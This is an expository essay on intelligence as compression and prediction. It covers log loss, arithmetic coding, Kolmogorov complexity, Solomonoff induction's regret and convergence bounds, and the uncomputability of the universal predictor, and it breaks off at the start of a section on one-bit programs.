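# Intelligence as Compression and Prediction: Solomonoff Induction, AIXI and Their Limits

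## Prediction, code length and programs: the background

In this theory of intelligence, a predictor is anything that reads the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability to each symbol that could come next. A compressor rewrites data in fewer bits, so that a second program, the decoder, can restore the original exactly. Both depend on regularity, because a pattern found in a sequence can be used to predict how it continues and to write it more briefly. From the 1960s on, several mathematicians and computer scientists built on this observation. Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal predictor, now called Solomonoff induction. Marcus Hutter combined it with a planner to define an ideal agent, AIXI. With Shane Legg, he also proposed the Legg–Hutter score, which ranks agents by their expected reward across all environments that a computer could simulate.

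People who say that better prediction makes a system more intelligent may be making any of three claims, which need very different support.

The first claim is a theorem that every predictor yields a compressor and vice versa, with the quality of one fixing the quality of the other. The second is an empirical claim that systems which compress better are also better at other tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) makes this claim in its title about language models, which are programs trained to predict text. The third is a proposed definition of intelligence as good prediction alone, or as good prediction with a planner attached. Hutter does not go as far as equating intelligence with prediction alone. His course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, list "data compression ≈ intelligence" among approaches that he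 considers too limited when taken separately. The informal definition he shares with Legg is about "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and a predictor on its own has no goals.

A proof settles the theorem. Only measurement can support the empirical claim, which might hold for one generation of systems and fail for the next. A definition of intelligence is a proposal about how to use the word, so we judge it by what it includes and what it leaves out. These three are easy to confuse. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that the usual training of language models minimises the length of a compressed file. This is correct, but it follows from the theorem alone and would be just as true of a model whose predictions were useless for anything except compression.

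### Log loss

The theorem applies to predictions scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/1024 gives a loss of 10 bits, and a probability of 1 gives no loss. If a predictor gives probability zero to something that then occurs, its total loss is infinite however well it predicts afterwards. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so losses add up as code lengths do.

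A predictor minimizes its average log loss by giving the true probabilities. If a coin lands heads three times in four, a predictor that gives heads 3/4 has an average loss of 0.811 bits per toss. This is the lowest average for any fixed prediction and is called the coin's entropy. A predictor that treats the coin as fair loses 1 bit per toss. An overconfident one that gives heads 0.99 does worse, averaging 1.67 bits, because its loss on the rare tails is so large. The extra loss from using the wrong probabilities (0.189 bits for the predictor that treats the coin as fair) is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

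Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, applied this measure to English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he started from 26 equally likely letters, which require 4.70 bits each. Knowing how frequent each letter is lowers the figure to 4.14 bits, knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the preceding two lowers it to about 3.3. He had no frequency tables for longer contexts, so he had people guess the next letter. From their guesses, he estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit per letter, given up to a hundred letters of context.

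### From predictions to code lengths

Shannon's guessing experiment contains the main idea of compression by prediction. In one version, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the right letter after each wrong guess. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, counting spaces as letters. The written record had a dash for every correct guess and the letter itself for every wrong one. Shannon observed that this record contains all the information in the original. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the passage by guessing each letter, keeping the guess wherever the record has a dash and using the recorded letter everywhere else.

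A guess, however, gives the most likely letter but not its probability. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco published in 1976, uses the predictor's probabilities. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 up to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible next symbol, making each piece's width proportional to the probability the predictor gives that symbol. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs, then divides that piece in the same way, using the predictor's probabilities for the following symbol.

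Suppose the only symbols are 0 and 1, the piece for 0 is always on the left, and the message is 011. The predictor assigns probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 to the message's three symbols, in order.

| Symbol that occurs | Its probability | Log loss (bits) | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.000 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.415 | 1/8 to 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.193 | 11/64 to 1/2 | 21/64 |

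Each step multiplies the width by the probability of the symbol, so the final width, 21/64, is the predictor's probability for the whole message. The ideal code length is −log₂(21/64), or about 1.61 bits, which is also the sum of the three log losses.

To get a codeword, the encoder looks for a string of bits that represents a region wholly inside the final interval. The string 01 represents all numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.01, which are the numbers from 1/4 up to 1/2. These all lie within the final interval, from 11/64 to 1/2, so 01 encodes the three symbols in two bits. The decoder runs the same predictor and makes the same cuts. The region from 1/4 to 1/2 lies below the first cut at 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It lies above the second cut at 1/8 and the third at 11/64, so the other two symbols are both 1. To stop there, the decoder needs either the length of the message or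 an end mark in it.

The gap between 1.61 and 2 comes from rounding, and the amount of rounding depends on where the interval falls. If the predictor had instead given 7/8 to a final 0, and 0 had occurred, the interval would run from 1/8 to 29/64. It would have the same width, but no two-bit region fits inside it, so the encoder would need three bits. (Delétang and colleagues' length formula gives two bits in both cases, which is enough only if something else marks where the codeword ends.) The excess is always less than two bits for the entire message, however long, so it is negligible for a file of a million symbols.

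In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon proved that no decodable code can have an average length below the entropy of the source. Arithmetic coding already comes within two bits of the predictor's log loss, so shortening the file by more than that requires a better predictor.

### From code lengths to predictions

The reverse direction derives probabilities from a compressor that contains no explicit ones. This works because the code must be decodable. Suppose that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a decoder reading a stream of bits can always tell where one codeword ends. Each codeword of length ℓ then corresponds to a region of width 2^(−ℓ) between 0 and 1, as 01 did above. The regions cannot overlap, because an overlap would mean that one codeword begins with another, so their widths add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it lets the numbers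 2^(−ℓ) serve as probabilities. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 correspond to probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the widths add up to less than 1, dividing each by their total gives probabilities that sum to 1.

We can turn any compressor into a predictor by appending each candidate for the next symbol to the sequence so far and measuring how much the compressed file grows. If one letter adds 2 bits and another adds 9, the compressor in effect gives the first letter 128 times the probability of the second. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. The resulting predictor can be crude, since gzip's output comes in whole bytes.

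The conversion doesn't reduce quality either. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) proves that if a code of this kind has an average length within ε bits of the entropy, the probabilities derived from it have an expected log loss within ε bits of the best possible.

### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem applies only to log loss, not to other measures of success such as accuracy. For example, one predictor of a binary sequence might assign probability 0.51 to the right symbol every time, while another assigns it 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth. If each has to name the more likely symbol, the first is never wrong and the second is wrong a tenth of the time. But the first averages a log loss of 0.97 bits per symbol and the second only 0.47, so the second compresses the sequence into a file about half as long.

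Log loss does not measure how useful a prediction is to someone who must act on it, because it ignores the consequences of their decision. Hutter gives the example of a person choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella causes 0.1 units of discomfort if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while sunglasses cause none in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. If it rains, a forecast of 60% has a log loss one bit lower than a forecast of 30%, but both lead the person to take the umbrella. Raising a forecast from 10% to 15% lowers the log loss on a rainy day by only about 0.58 bits, but changes the choice from sunglasses to the umbrella.

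The theorem also leaves out running time. Arithmetic coding is fast if the predictor is fast, since it needs one set of probabilities per symbol. But a source may be easy to run even though no fast predictor can predict it well. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, a program draws a short random seed, stretches it into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one, and prints the string followed by the seed. The printout contains no more information than the seed. A predictor with unlimited time could exploit this by trying every seed. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as modern cryptography assumes, no fast predictor can do so. Converting code lengths back to probabilities can also be slow, because for long messages the normalising step may run over exponentially many candidates. It is largely an open problem how much of the equivalence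 holds for efficient algorithms.

Shannon's thinned-out text is useless without the twin who decodes it, and the twin must be, in Shannon's words, "mathematically, not just biologically identical". Software encoders and decoders must likewise use exactly the same probabilities. If these differ even slightly at one step, the intervals diverge and the message can come out garbled, whereas bad probabilities that both share only make the file longer. A compression score is also meaningless unless it includes the size of the decoder, because, as Greene (2026) remarks in *Compression and Intelligence*, a decoder could simply contain the file and print it. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compresses one gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, but that figure rises to 1,408.9% when Delétang and colleagues include the parameters.

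### Kolmogorov complexity

If the decoder's length counts, we can combine the decoder and the encoded data into a single program that prints the data, and ask how short that program can be. The program runs on a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, including a simulation of any other computer. An ordinary personal computer would qualify if it had unlimited memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print x and halt. A string of a million ones has a tiny K because a short program can print it. The same is true of the first million digits of π, even though they look random by any count of frequencies.

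K reflects regularities that practical compressors miss. For example, a very short program can print the whole numbers in binary without gaps (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) for as long as one likes. The compression method LZ78 approaches the entropy of any source with stable statistics, but Goldberg and colleagues note that it does not compress this sequence in the long run. Most strings, however, have no short program. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than 10 bits.

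The usual definition requires programs to mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then applies to programs as it does to codewords, and so allows Solomonoff's universal prior to give every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length.

K depends on the machine, which is awkward for something meant to measure the data. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let U be a universal machine and T any other machine. Then there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

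K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + c.

The proof puts an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like T, in front of the shortest program that prints x on T. The combination prints x on U and is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. If both machines are universal, the same argument works in the other direction, so their complexities differ by at most a constant. The constant becomes insignificant per symbol on a long enough string, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is small. Hutter assumes that short interpreters exist between natural programming languages, and suggests fewer than 100,000 bits as a standard for "natural". For a string of a few hundred bits, a constant of that size could outweigh everything else that contributes to its complexity.

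No program can compute K, either. Suppose one could, and that it is 10,000 bits long. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million. Such a string exists because only finitely many strings have programs shorter than a million bits. The second program consists of the first, a short loop, and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write in a self-delimiting way. It is therefore not much longer than 10,000 bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument works whatever the length of the first program, since the target number can always be made larger.

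An algorithm can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will halt, so the algorithm never indicates that its estimate is final. A quantity that can be approximated in this way is called limit-computable. The length of a real compressor's output plus the length of its decoder also gives an upper bound on K(x), but no compressor can certify that the bound is close.

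### Two-part codes and minimum description length

In practice people restrict the search to descriptions in two parts. The first part states a model, and the second states the data using the probabilities that the model gives. If P is a computable probability distribution, then

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + c,

so the total length of such a description, with the model written as briefly as possible, is at most a constant short of K(x). The principle of minimum description length is to choose the model that makes the total smallest. Take 1,000 tosses of a coin, of which 750 came up heads. Under the model of a fair coin the tosses cost 1,000 bits. A model with heads at 3/4 brings this down to 811 bits, plus about 10 to state the bias to the nearest thousandth, and is clearly better. A "model" that lists every toss leaves nothing for the second part but costs 1,000 bits by itself, so memorising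 gains nothing. The principle also explains why most people continue 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5. Hutter exhibits a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 29, but stating its coefficients takes more bits than stating "count upwards".

When the model is a large neural network, the first part is much longer than the second, but it need not be sent. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes a piece of data with it, the receiver decodes the piece, and both then train their copies on that piece in exactly the same way before going on to the next. Greene explains that the total code length is the sum of the log losses on each piece plus the length of the training program, however many parameters the network has. This method, called prequential coding, takes the speed of learning into account, because a network that learns slowly has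 higher losses on the early data.

### The order of the ideas

Shannon's 1948 theory assumes that sender and receiver already have the right probabilities. Solomonoff asked where those probabilities should come from, first in a 1960 report and then fully in two 1964 papers. He proposed weighting hypotheses by the length of the programs that express them. Andrey Kolmogorov independently published the shortest-program measure in 1965. He was more interested in what makes a sequence random than in predicting how it continues. He acknowledged Solomonoff's work when he learned of it, but the measure kept Kolmogorov's name. Gregory Chaitin independently reached similar ideas in papers of 1966 and 1969. In 1978, Rissanen made description length a practical principle for statisticians by replacing the uncomputable K with codes that a computer can evaluate. All of this work concerned an observer who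 watches a sequence and cannot affect it. In 2000, Hutter proposed putting Solomonoff's predictor inside an agent whose actions change what it will see next.

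## Solomonoff induction: predicting with every program at once

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses about where its data come from and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight. It predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions according to their weights. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Bayes' rule specifies this update, but not which hypotheses to include or how to weight them at the start. Solomonoff included every program and halved the weight for each extra bit of length. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced what we now call Kolmogorov complexity only as an aid to defining this prior. His 1964 presentation was not fully rigorous. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied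 the precise framework in 1970 and 1971.

### Feeding a machine random bits

Levin's framework uses monotone machines, which read their input and write their output one bit at a time and can never change what they have written. They need not halt, so their output may be infinite. Let U be a universal monotone machine, and suppose each input bit is chosen by a fair coin flip. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the string x.

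Since a particular string of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), this is the same as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p, and the sum runs over every input p that U has read at the exact moment it writes the last bit of x. Without that condition, the sum would count the same event many times, because every longer input that begins with p also makes U write x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

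### An example with four programs

Suppose the machine has only four programs, with lengths of 3, 5, 7 and 8 bits. A real universal machine has infinitely many. The first prints ones forever, the second prints 101010..., and the third prints 110110.... The fourth copies the rest of its random input to the output, so it prints fair coin flips. The programs' starting weights are 1/8, 1/32, 1/128 and 1/256. The table shows these weights, in units of 1/2048, and how they change as the data 110 arrive.

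| Data so far | Ones (3 bits) | 1010... (5 bits) | 110110... (7 bits) | Coin flips (8 bits) | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 256 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 340/344 = 0.988 |
| 1 | 256 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 274/340 = 0.806 |
| 11 | 256 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 257/274 = 0.938 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 33/34 = 0.971 |

The first two programs drop out as soon as they contradict the data. The coin-flip program never contradicts the data, but it loses half its weight with every bit because it gave that bit a probability of 1/2. After 110, the third program has 16/17 of the remaining weight and predicts a 1 with certainty. The coin-flip program has the other 1/17 and predicts a 1 with probability 1/2. The weighted average is 16/17 + 1/34 = 33/34.

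The definition of M gives the same answer. This machine prints 110 on two inputs, the 7-bit program and the 8-bit program followed by the bits 110, which it copies. Their probabilities sum to 2^(−7) + 2^(−11) = 17/2048. For 1101 the sum is 2^(−7) + 2^(−12) = 33/4096, and dividing the second sum by the first gives 33/34.

### The same prior as a mixture

In the example, the 11-bit input contributes the weight of the coin-flip program, 2^(−8), times the probability 1/8 that this program prints 110. We can sort the inputs of a real universal machine in the same way. Some begin with a description of another machine T, and the random bits that follow then serve as T's input. Every T therefore contributes its own probabilities, with a weight that depends on the length of its description. This leads to the second form of the universal prior:

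ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Here ν(x) is the probability that a hypothesis ν gives to sequences beginning with x, and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. The sum covers all semi-computable semi-measures. "Semi-computable" means that an algorithm can produce estimates of ν(x) that never fall and that converge to the true value. For M, such an algorithm tries all inputs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ) whenever it finds an ℓ-bit input that prints x.

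The two forms differ by at most a factor that does not depend on x. Sterkenburg also gives an exact correspondence. If the weights may be any computable positive numbers that sum to at most 1, every universal machine's M is such a mixture, and every such mixture is the M of some universal machine.

### Why semi-measures, and where the missing probability goes

In 1964, Solomonoff considered a mixture whose hypotheses are the computable probability measures, those for which an algorithm can calculate the probability of any string as accurately as we like. He noted that no algorithm computes this mixture. The difficulty is listing the measures. A monotone machine defines a probability measure only if, on random input, it prints forever with probability 1, and no general test can establish this. Levin's framework therefore includes all monotone machines, even those that stop printing, which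 an algorithm can list by going through every possible machine description.

The drawback is that the probabilities for the next bit may add up to less than 1. In a probability measure, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x, because one of the two bits must come next, but in a semi-measure they may add up to less. If we add a fifth program to the example, 6 bits long, which prints 11 and then computes forever without printing anything else, it adds 32 units to the weight of 11 and nothing to that of 110 or 111. After 11, the predictor then gives probability 257/306 to a 1 and 17/306 to a 0. The remaining 32/306 is the probability that no further bit arrives.

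Some researchers interpret this remainder as something like the probability that the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that the framework is supposed to be universal because any prediction problem can be encoded as a binary sequence, so the end of the universe could be encoded in the sequence too. In his view, semi-measures are mainly a formal device for getting a list that contains its own mixture. This seems right for a predictor that only has to predict the next bit, since it never has to report the remainder.

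Solomonoff preferred to remove the remainder by scaling the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the example, this turns 257/306 and 17/306 back into 257/274 and 17/274. The scaled version is a probability measure, and Solomonoff notes in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that its errors have a smaller bound. But it is no longer semi-computable, only limit-computable.

Hutter's (2005) results in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* bear on whether a different list could avoid the compromise. He compared seven classes of measures and semi-measures to find which contain a member that dominates every member of another class, meaning that it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other member gives it. No computable semi-measure dominates even all the computable measures. Among these seven classes, the semi-computable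 semi-measures are the largest that any limit-computable mixture can dominate.

### Dominance and the regret bound

The property that Hutter was looking for is dominance, and for the mixture ξ the proof takes one line. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), for every ν on the list and every string x.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) uses an equally short proof for the coin-flip form. If T has a description of ℓ bits, random input begins with that description with probability 2^(−ℓ), and U then behaves exactly like T. So M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that T prints x.

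Dominance limits the predictor's regret, which is the extra total log loss it suffers compared with a rival on the same data. Since the total log loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability given to x,

regret = −log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) = log₂(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(ν).

For a mixture with other weights, the bound is −log₂ w, where w is the rival's weight. It holds for every individual sequence of any length, without any assumption about where the data came from, so it remains true even if every hypothesis on the list is false. A rival that takes 1,000 bits to describe can beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, whether the sequence has a thousand symbols or a trillion.

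In the four-program example, the 7-bit program predicts 110 with no loss, while the mixture loses 4.34 bits, nearly all of it on the final 0. The mixture's loss is below the 7-bit bound mostly because the four weights add up to only 43/256. Scaling them to add up to 1 raises the 7-bit program's initial share to 2/43 and tightens the bound to 4.43 bits. If the pattern 110110... continued forever, the mixture's remaining losses would total less than 0.09 bits.

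Apart from rounding, the mixture's code for x is therefore never longer than a two-part code, which takes K(ν) − log₂ ν(x) bits, and using the mixture doesn't require choosing a model ν.

Troiani and Murfet show that a list of programs can predict nearly as well as the continuous families of models that statisticians use. A coin has uncountably many possible biases but there are only countably many programs, so most biases have no program that describes them exactly. A Bayesian statistician would average over all the biases, using some prior. Troiani and Murfet construct a single machine that approximates this average. It draws a bias from the prior in stages, narrowing the range as the data get longer, and prints tosses using the centre of the current range. At step t the approximation changes the natural logarithm of the probability by at most 1/t², so the total change is at most π²/6 however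 many tosses there are.

By dominance, M's code length exceeds the statistician's by at most a constant. The proof covers any computable model whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters and stay away from zero. For a regular model with d parameters and independent data from within the family, the total extra code length compared with using the true parameters grows like (d/2) log₂ n. With one parameter and 1,000 tosses, this is about 5 bits, plus the constant. The regret against a coin with an uncomputable bias may therefore grow without limit, but so slowly that it tends to zero per toss.

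### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound compares the predictor with rivals. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a theorem that compares it with the truth. Suppose that the data come from a computable probability measure μ, called the source. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the universal predictor gives to a 0 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square that difference. Solomonoff's theorem states that the expected sum of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

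(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound in this form. For M itself, Hutter adds a constant independent of the source, because M and the mixture are equal only up to a constant factor. With general weights, the bound is half the natural logarithm of 1/w, as in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007).

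The proof starts from the regret bound, with μ as the rival. Regret never exceeds K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural units, so expected regret doesn't either. Expected regret is also the sum, over all steps, of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. For a binary symbol, this divergence in natural units is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities. For example, if a predictor treats the 3/4 coin as fair, the divergence is 0.189 bits, or 0.131 in natural units, and twice the squared difference is 2 × (1/4)² = 0.125. The expected sum of squared differences is therefore at most (K(μ) ln 2)/2.

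For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 347. An error of 0.1 in the probability contributes 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of steps with an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, out of infinitely many. Because the expected total is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability 1. The same predictor converges to the true probabilities for a biased coin, a process with a long memory, or any other computable source, without a prior chosen for that source.

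The figure of 347 is an average over the sequences the source might produce, and the total for an unlucky sequence could be higher. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a stronger result for a related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance. For a 1,000-bit source, the expected total of this distance is at most 693, and the probability that the total exceeds 713 is at most e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

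If the source is deterministic, no averaging is needed. The true sequence has probability 1 under its own program, so the predictor's total log loss on it is at most the length of that program. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss grows by at least one bit, so with a 1,000-bit program this can happen at most 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the differences between 1 and the probability given to the correct symbol add up to at most K ln 2, or about 693 in this case.

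### Occam and Epicurus

Solomonoff induction can be read as combining two old maxims. One is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and the other is the principle of multiple explanations, attributed to Epicurus, which is to keep every hypothesis that fits. The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, but every program is kept until the data contradict it.

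The four-program example shows why it is useful to keep programs other than the best one. After 110, a predictor that followed only the best program would give probability 1 to another 1. If a 0 came instead, its log loss would be infinite. The mixture gives the 0 a probability of 1/34, so its loss is 5.09 bits. Only the coin-flip program is then left, so it gets all the weight. From then on the mixture predicts 1/2, which is correct if the data are coin flips.

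The case for favoring simpler hypotheses, as Occam's razor does, is more contested. Hutter argues that weights of the form 2^(−K(ν)) are better than any alternative, because they dominate every other computable choice of weights. If a program of c bits computes a different prior, that prior gives no hypothesis more than about 2^c times its weight under the universal prior. Switching to the new prior could therefore improve the regret bound by only about c bits, whichever hypothesis turned out to be the best.

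Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's success. He notes that replacing the fair coin that supplies the input with almost any other computable random source gives the same class of universal predictors. If the coin lands heads three times in four, for example, a long program made mostly of heads can have more weight than a shorter one made of tails, so weight no longer depends only on length. Every predictor in the class converges because of dominance, which requires only that each hypothesis start with some positive weight.

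Both arguments are mathematically correct, but they answer different questions. Hutter's shows that preferring short programs is a safe choice when one has no better information, at least if c is small. It does not show that the world is simple or that simpler hypotheses are more often true. The convergence theorem does not assume either claim. It applies to a source with a billion-bit description as well as to one with a ten-bit description, although the limit on total error is a hundred million times higher for the billion-bit source.

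### Limits of the guarantee

The convergence theorem requires a computable source. Sterkenburg calls this an inductive assumption, but a very weak one. He cites the statistician Schervish, who remarked that statisticians are restricted to what is computable but that nature, as far as he knew, was not. If the source is uncomputable, the regret bound still holds, so the predictor will do nearly as well as any semi-computable rival, but it may predict badly if all the rivals do.

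The theorem also limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur, so they might arrive in isolated bursts. Solomonoff wrote in 2008 that the errors in individual bits must decrease faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data, but Hutter had pointed out in 2005 that this conclusion requires the errors to shrink steadily. Suppose the squared error is 1/k² at step 10^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero at every other step. The sum is finite, about 1.64, yet at step one million the squared error is 1/36, far larger than one millionth.

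Even a simple source can cause errors late in the sequence. A program that prints ones until step N and zeros afterwards need not be much longer than the description of N, and a short description can name an enormous number, such as 10 to the power of ten billion. A predictor that has seen only ones can't distinguish this source from one that prints ones forever, so it will be almost certain of another 1 when the first zero comes. Solomonoff gives a more everyday example, in which a system answers algebra questions until its errors are small, and then the questions turn to linguistics. A source that covers both subjects has a longer description, so the theorem's limit on total error is higher, and many of the errors can come after the change. In practice, we rarely know the length of the source's description, so we can't tell how much of the total error is still to come.

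Even when its errors are small, the predictor can be badly wrong about the odds of a rare event. The theorem concerns the difference between two probabilities, which can be tiny even when their ratio is large. In Hutter's example, the true hypothesis gives a 1 the probability 1/(2t³) at step t, and a false one gives it 1/(2t²). If the two start with equal weights, the false hypothesis still has about 44% of the weight after a long run of zeros. At step 1,000 the mixture therefore gives a 1 more than 400 times its true probability, although both probabilities are less than one in a million. The ratio tends to 1 for the symbols that actually occur, but it need not do so for other possible symbols.

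The theorem does have consequences for decisions in which each loss is between 0 and 1. Hutter compares someone who minimises expected loss using the universal predictor with someone who does so knowing the true source μ. The square root of total expected loss is at most √(2 ln 2 × K(μ)) higher for the person using the universal predictor, or about 37 higher for a 1,000-bit source. If the informed person's total expected loss is 1,000,000, the other's is at most about 1,076,000, or 7.6% more.

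This result holds only if the decision does not influence future observations, a condition Hutter states in his course. Carrying an umbrella does not change tomorrow's weather, so the best policy is to minimise the expected loss each day. In chess, a move affects later positions, so the move with the best immediate result may lose the game. Convergence along the observed sequence is also not enough for choosing between actions. A driver who takes the same road every day can learn to predict its traffic almost perfectly but gets no data about other roads, and the theorem does not limit the error of predictions about them. AIXI uses a version of the universal prior to plan actions, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

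## Why the universal predictor cannot be computed, and how far it depends on the programming language

Solomonoff's guarantees apply to a predictor that no computer can run. They also hold whichever universal machine is used to define it, although different machines can give very different predictions from the same data. Defenders have a standard reply to each problem, but they probably cannot use both replies at once.

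### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find formal rules for learning from experience. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Putnam required that a universal method eventually detect every computable pattern and that an algorithm be able to carry it out. He showed that no method meets both conditions. His proof was somewhat involved, but there is a short version for predictors that give probabilities.

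Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far. If it assigns 1 a probability of at least 1/2, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The table shows this for Laplace's rule, which assigns 1 the probability (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2).

| Sequence so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written |
|---|---|---|
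| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is 010101..., a pattern that Laplace's rule never detects. Whatever the predictor, each bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so after n steps the total log loss is at least n bits. (A computer may be unable to tell a probability of exactly 1/2 from one slightly below it. It can instead calculate both probabilities to within 0.01 and write the bit with the smaller estimate, whose true probability is then at most 0.51.)

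The sequence is computable, because a program for it needs only the predictor's code and a short loop. Another predictor that runs this program predicts every bit with certainty and has zero loss. The original predictor's regret against it therefore grows without limit, whereas dominance would keep that regret below a constant.

Mixing Laplace's rule with a rival that predicts alternating bits would fix its failure on this sequence. But the mixture is also computable, so the same procedure produces another sequence on which it fails. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the rival needs only about as much computing time as the predictor it beats, so its advantage doesn't come from a faster computer.

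### Levin's semi-measures and the failure of the escape

This argument does not seem to apply to Levin's semi-measures, and the reason is easier to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose an algorithm could list all the functions that some program computes for every whole number. Let g(n) be one more than the value of the n-th function at n. Then g is computable but differs from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. There is no contradiction if the list may also include programs that never finish on some inputs, because the program for g can then be in place i on the list as long as it never finishes on input i. Similarly, the list of semi-measures can contain its own mixture because the programs on that list may stop printing.

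However, a prediction is a ratio of two values of M, M(x1)/M(x). An algorithm can approach both values from below, but their ratio may rise or fall as it does so. In the earlier example with four programs, suppose that the data so far are a single 1 and that a search finds the programs in order of length. Its successive estimates of the probability of another 1 are 1, 0.800, 0.810 and 0.806. The search never shows whether the next program will raise or lower the estimate.

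Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no better algorithm could avoid this. M is semi-computable, but its predictions are only limit-computable. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. If an algorithm could approach the predictions from below, it would eventually confirm every case in which the predictor gave the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1. We run this algorithm in parallel on 1, 11, 111 and so on until it confirms one such case, which must happen because the sequence of endless ones is computable and the predictor converges on it. We write down that string of ones and then a 0, add ones again until the algorithm gives another confirmation, write another 0, and so on forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet infinitely often the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2 and a 0 follows. This contradicts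 the predictor's convergence on every computable sequence.

Other definitions don't avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter found that a version of M without the programs that print only finitely many bits isn't even limit-computable on some universal machines. The class of all limit-computable predictors has no universal member either, because Putnam's construction works there too if the computer that carries it out can consult an oracle that reveals which programs halt. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal arguments can be repeated at every higher level of computability.

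Anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor has to stop and act on the current estimate. Sterkenburg observes that if an algorithm decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and can no longer be universal. If no algorithm decides, a computer can't carry out the whole procedure.

### A one-bit program for any string

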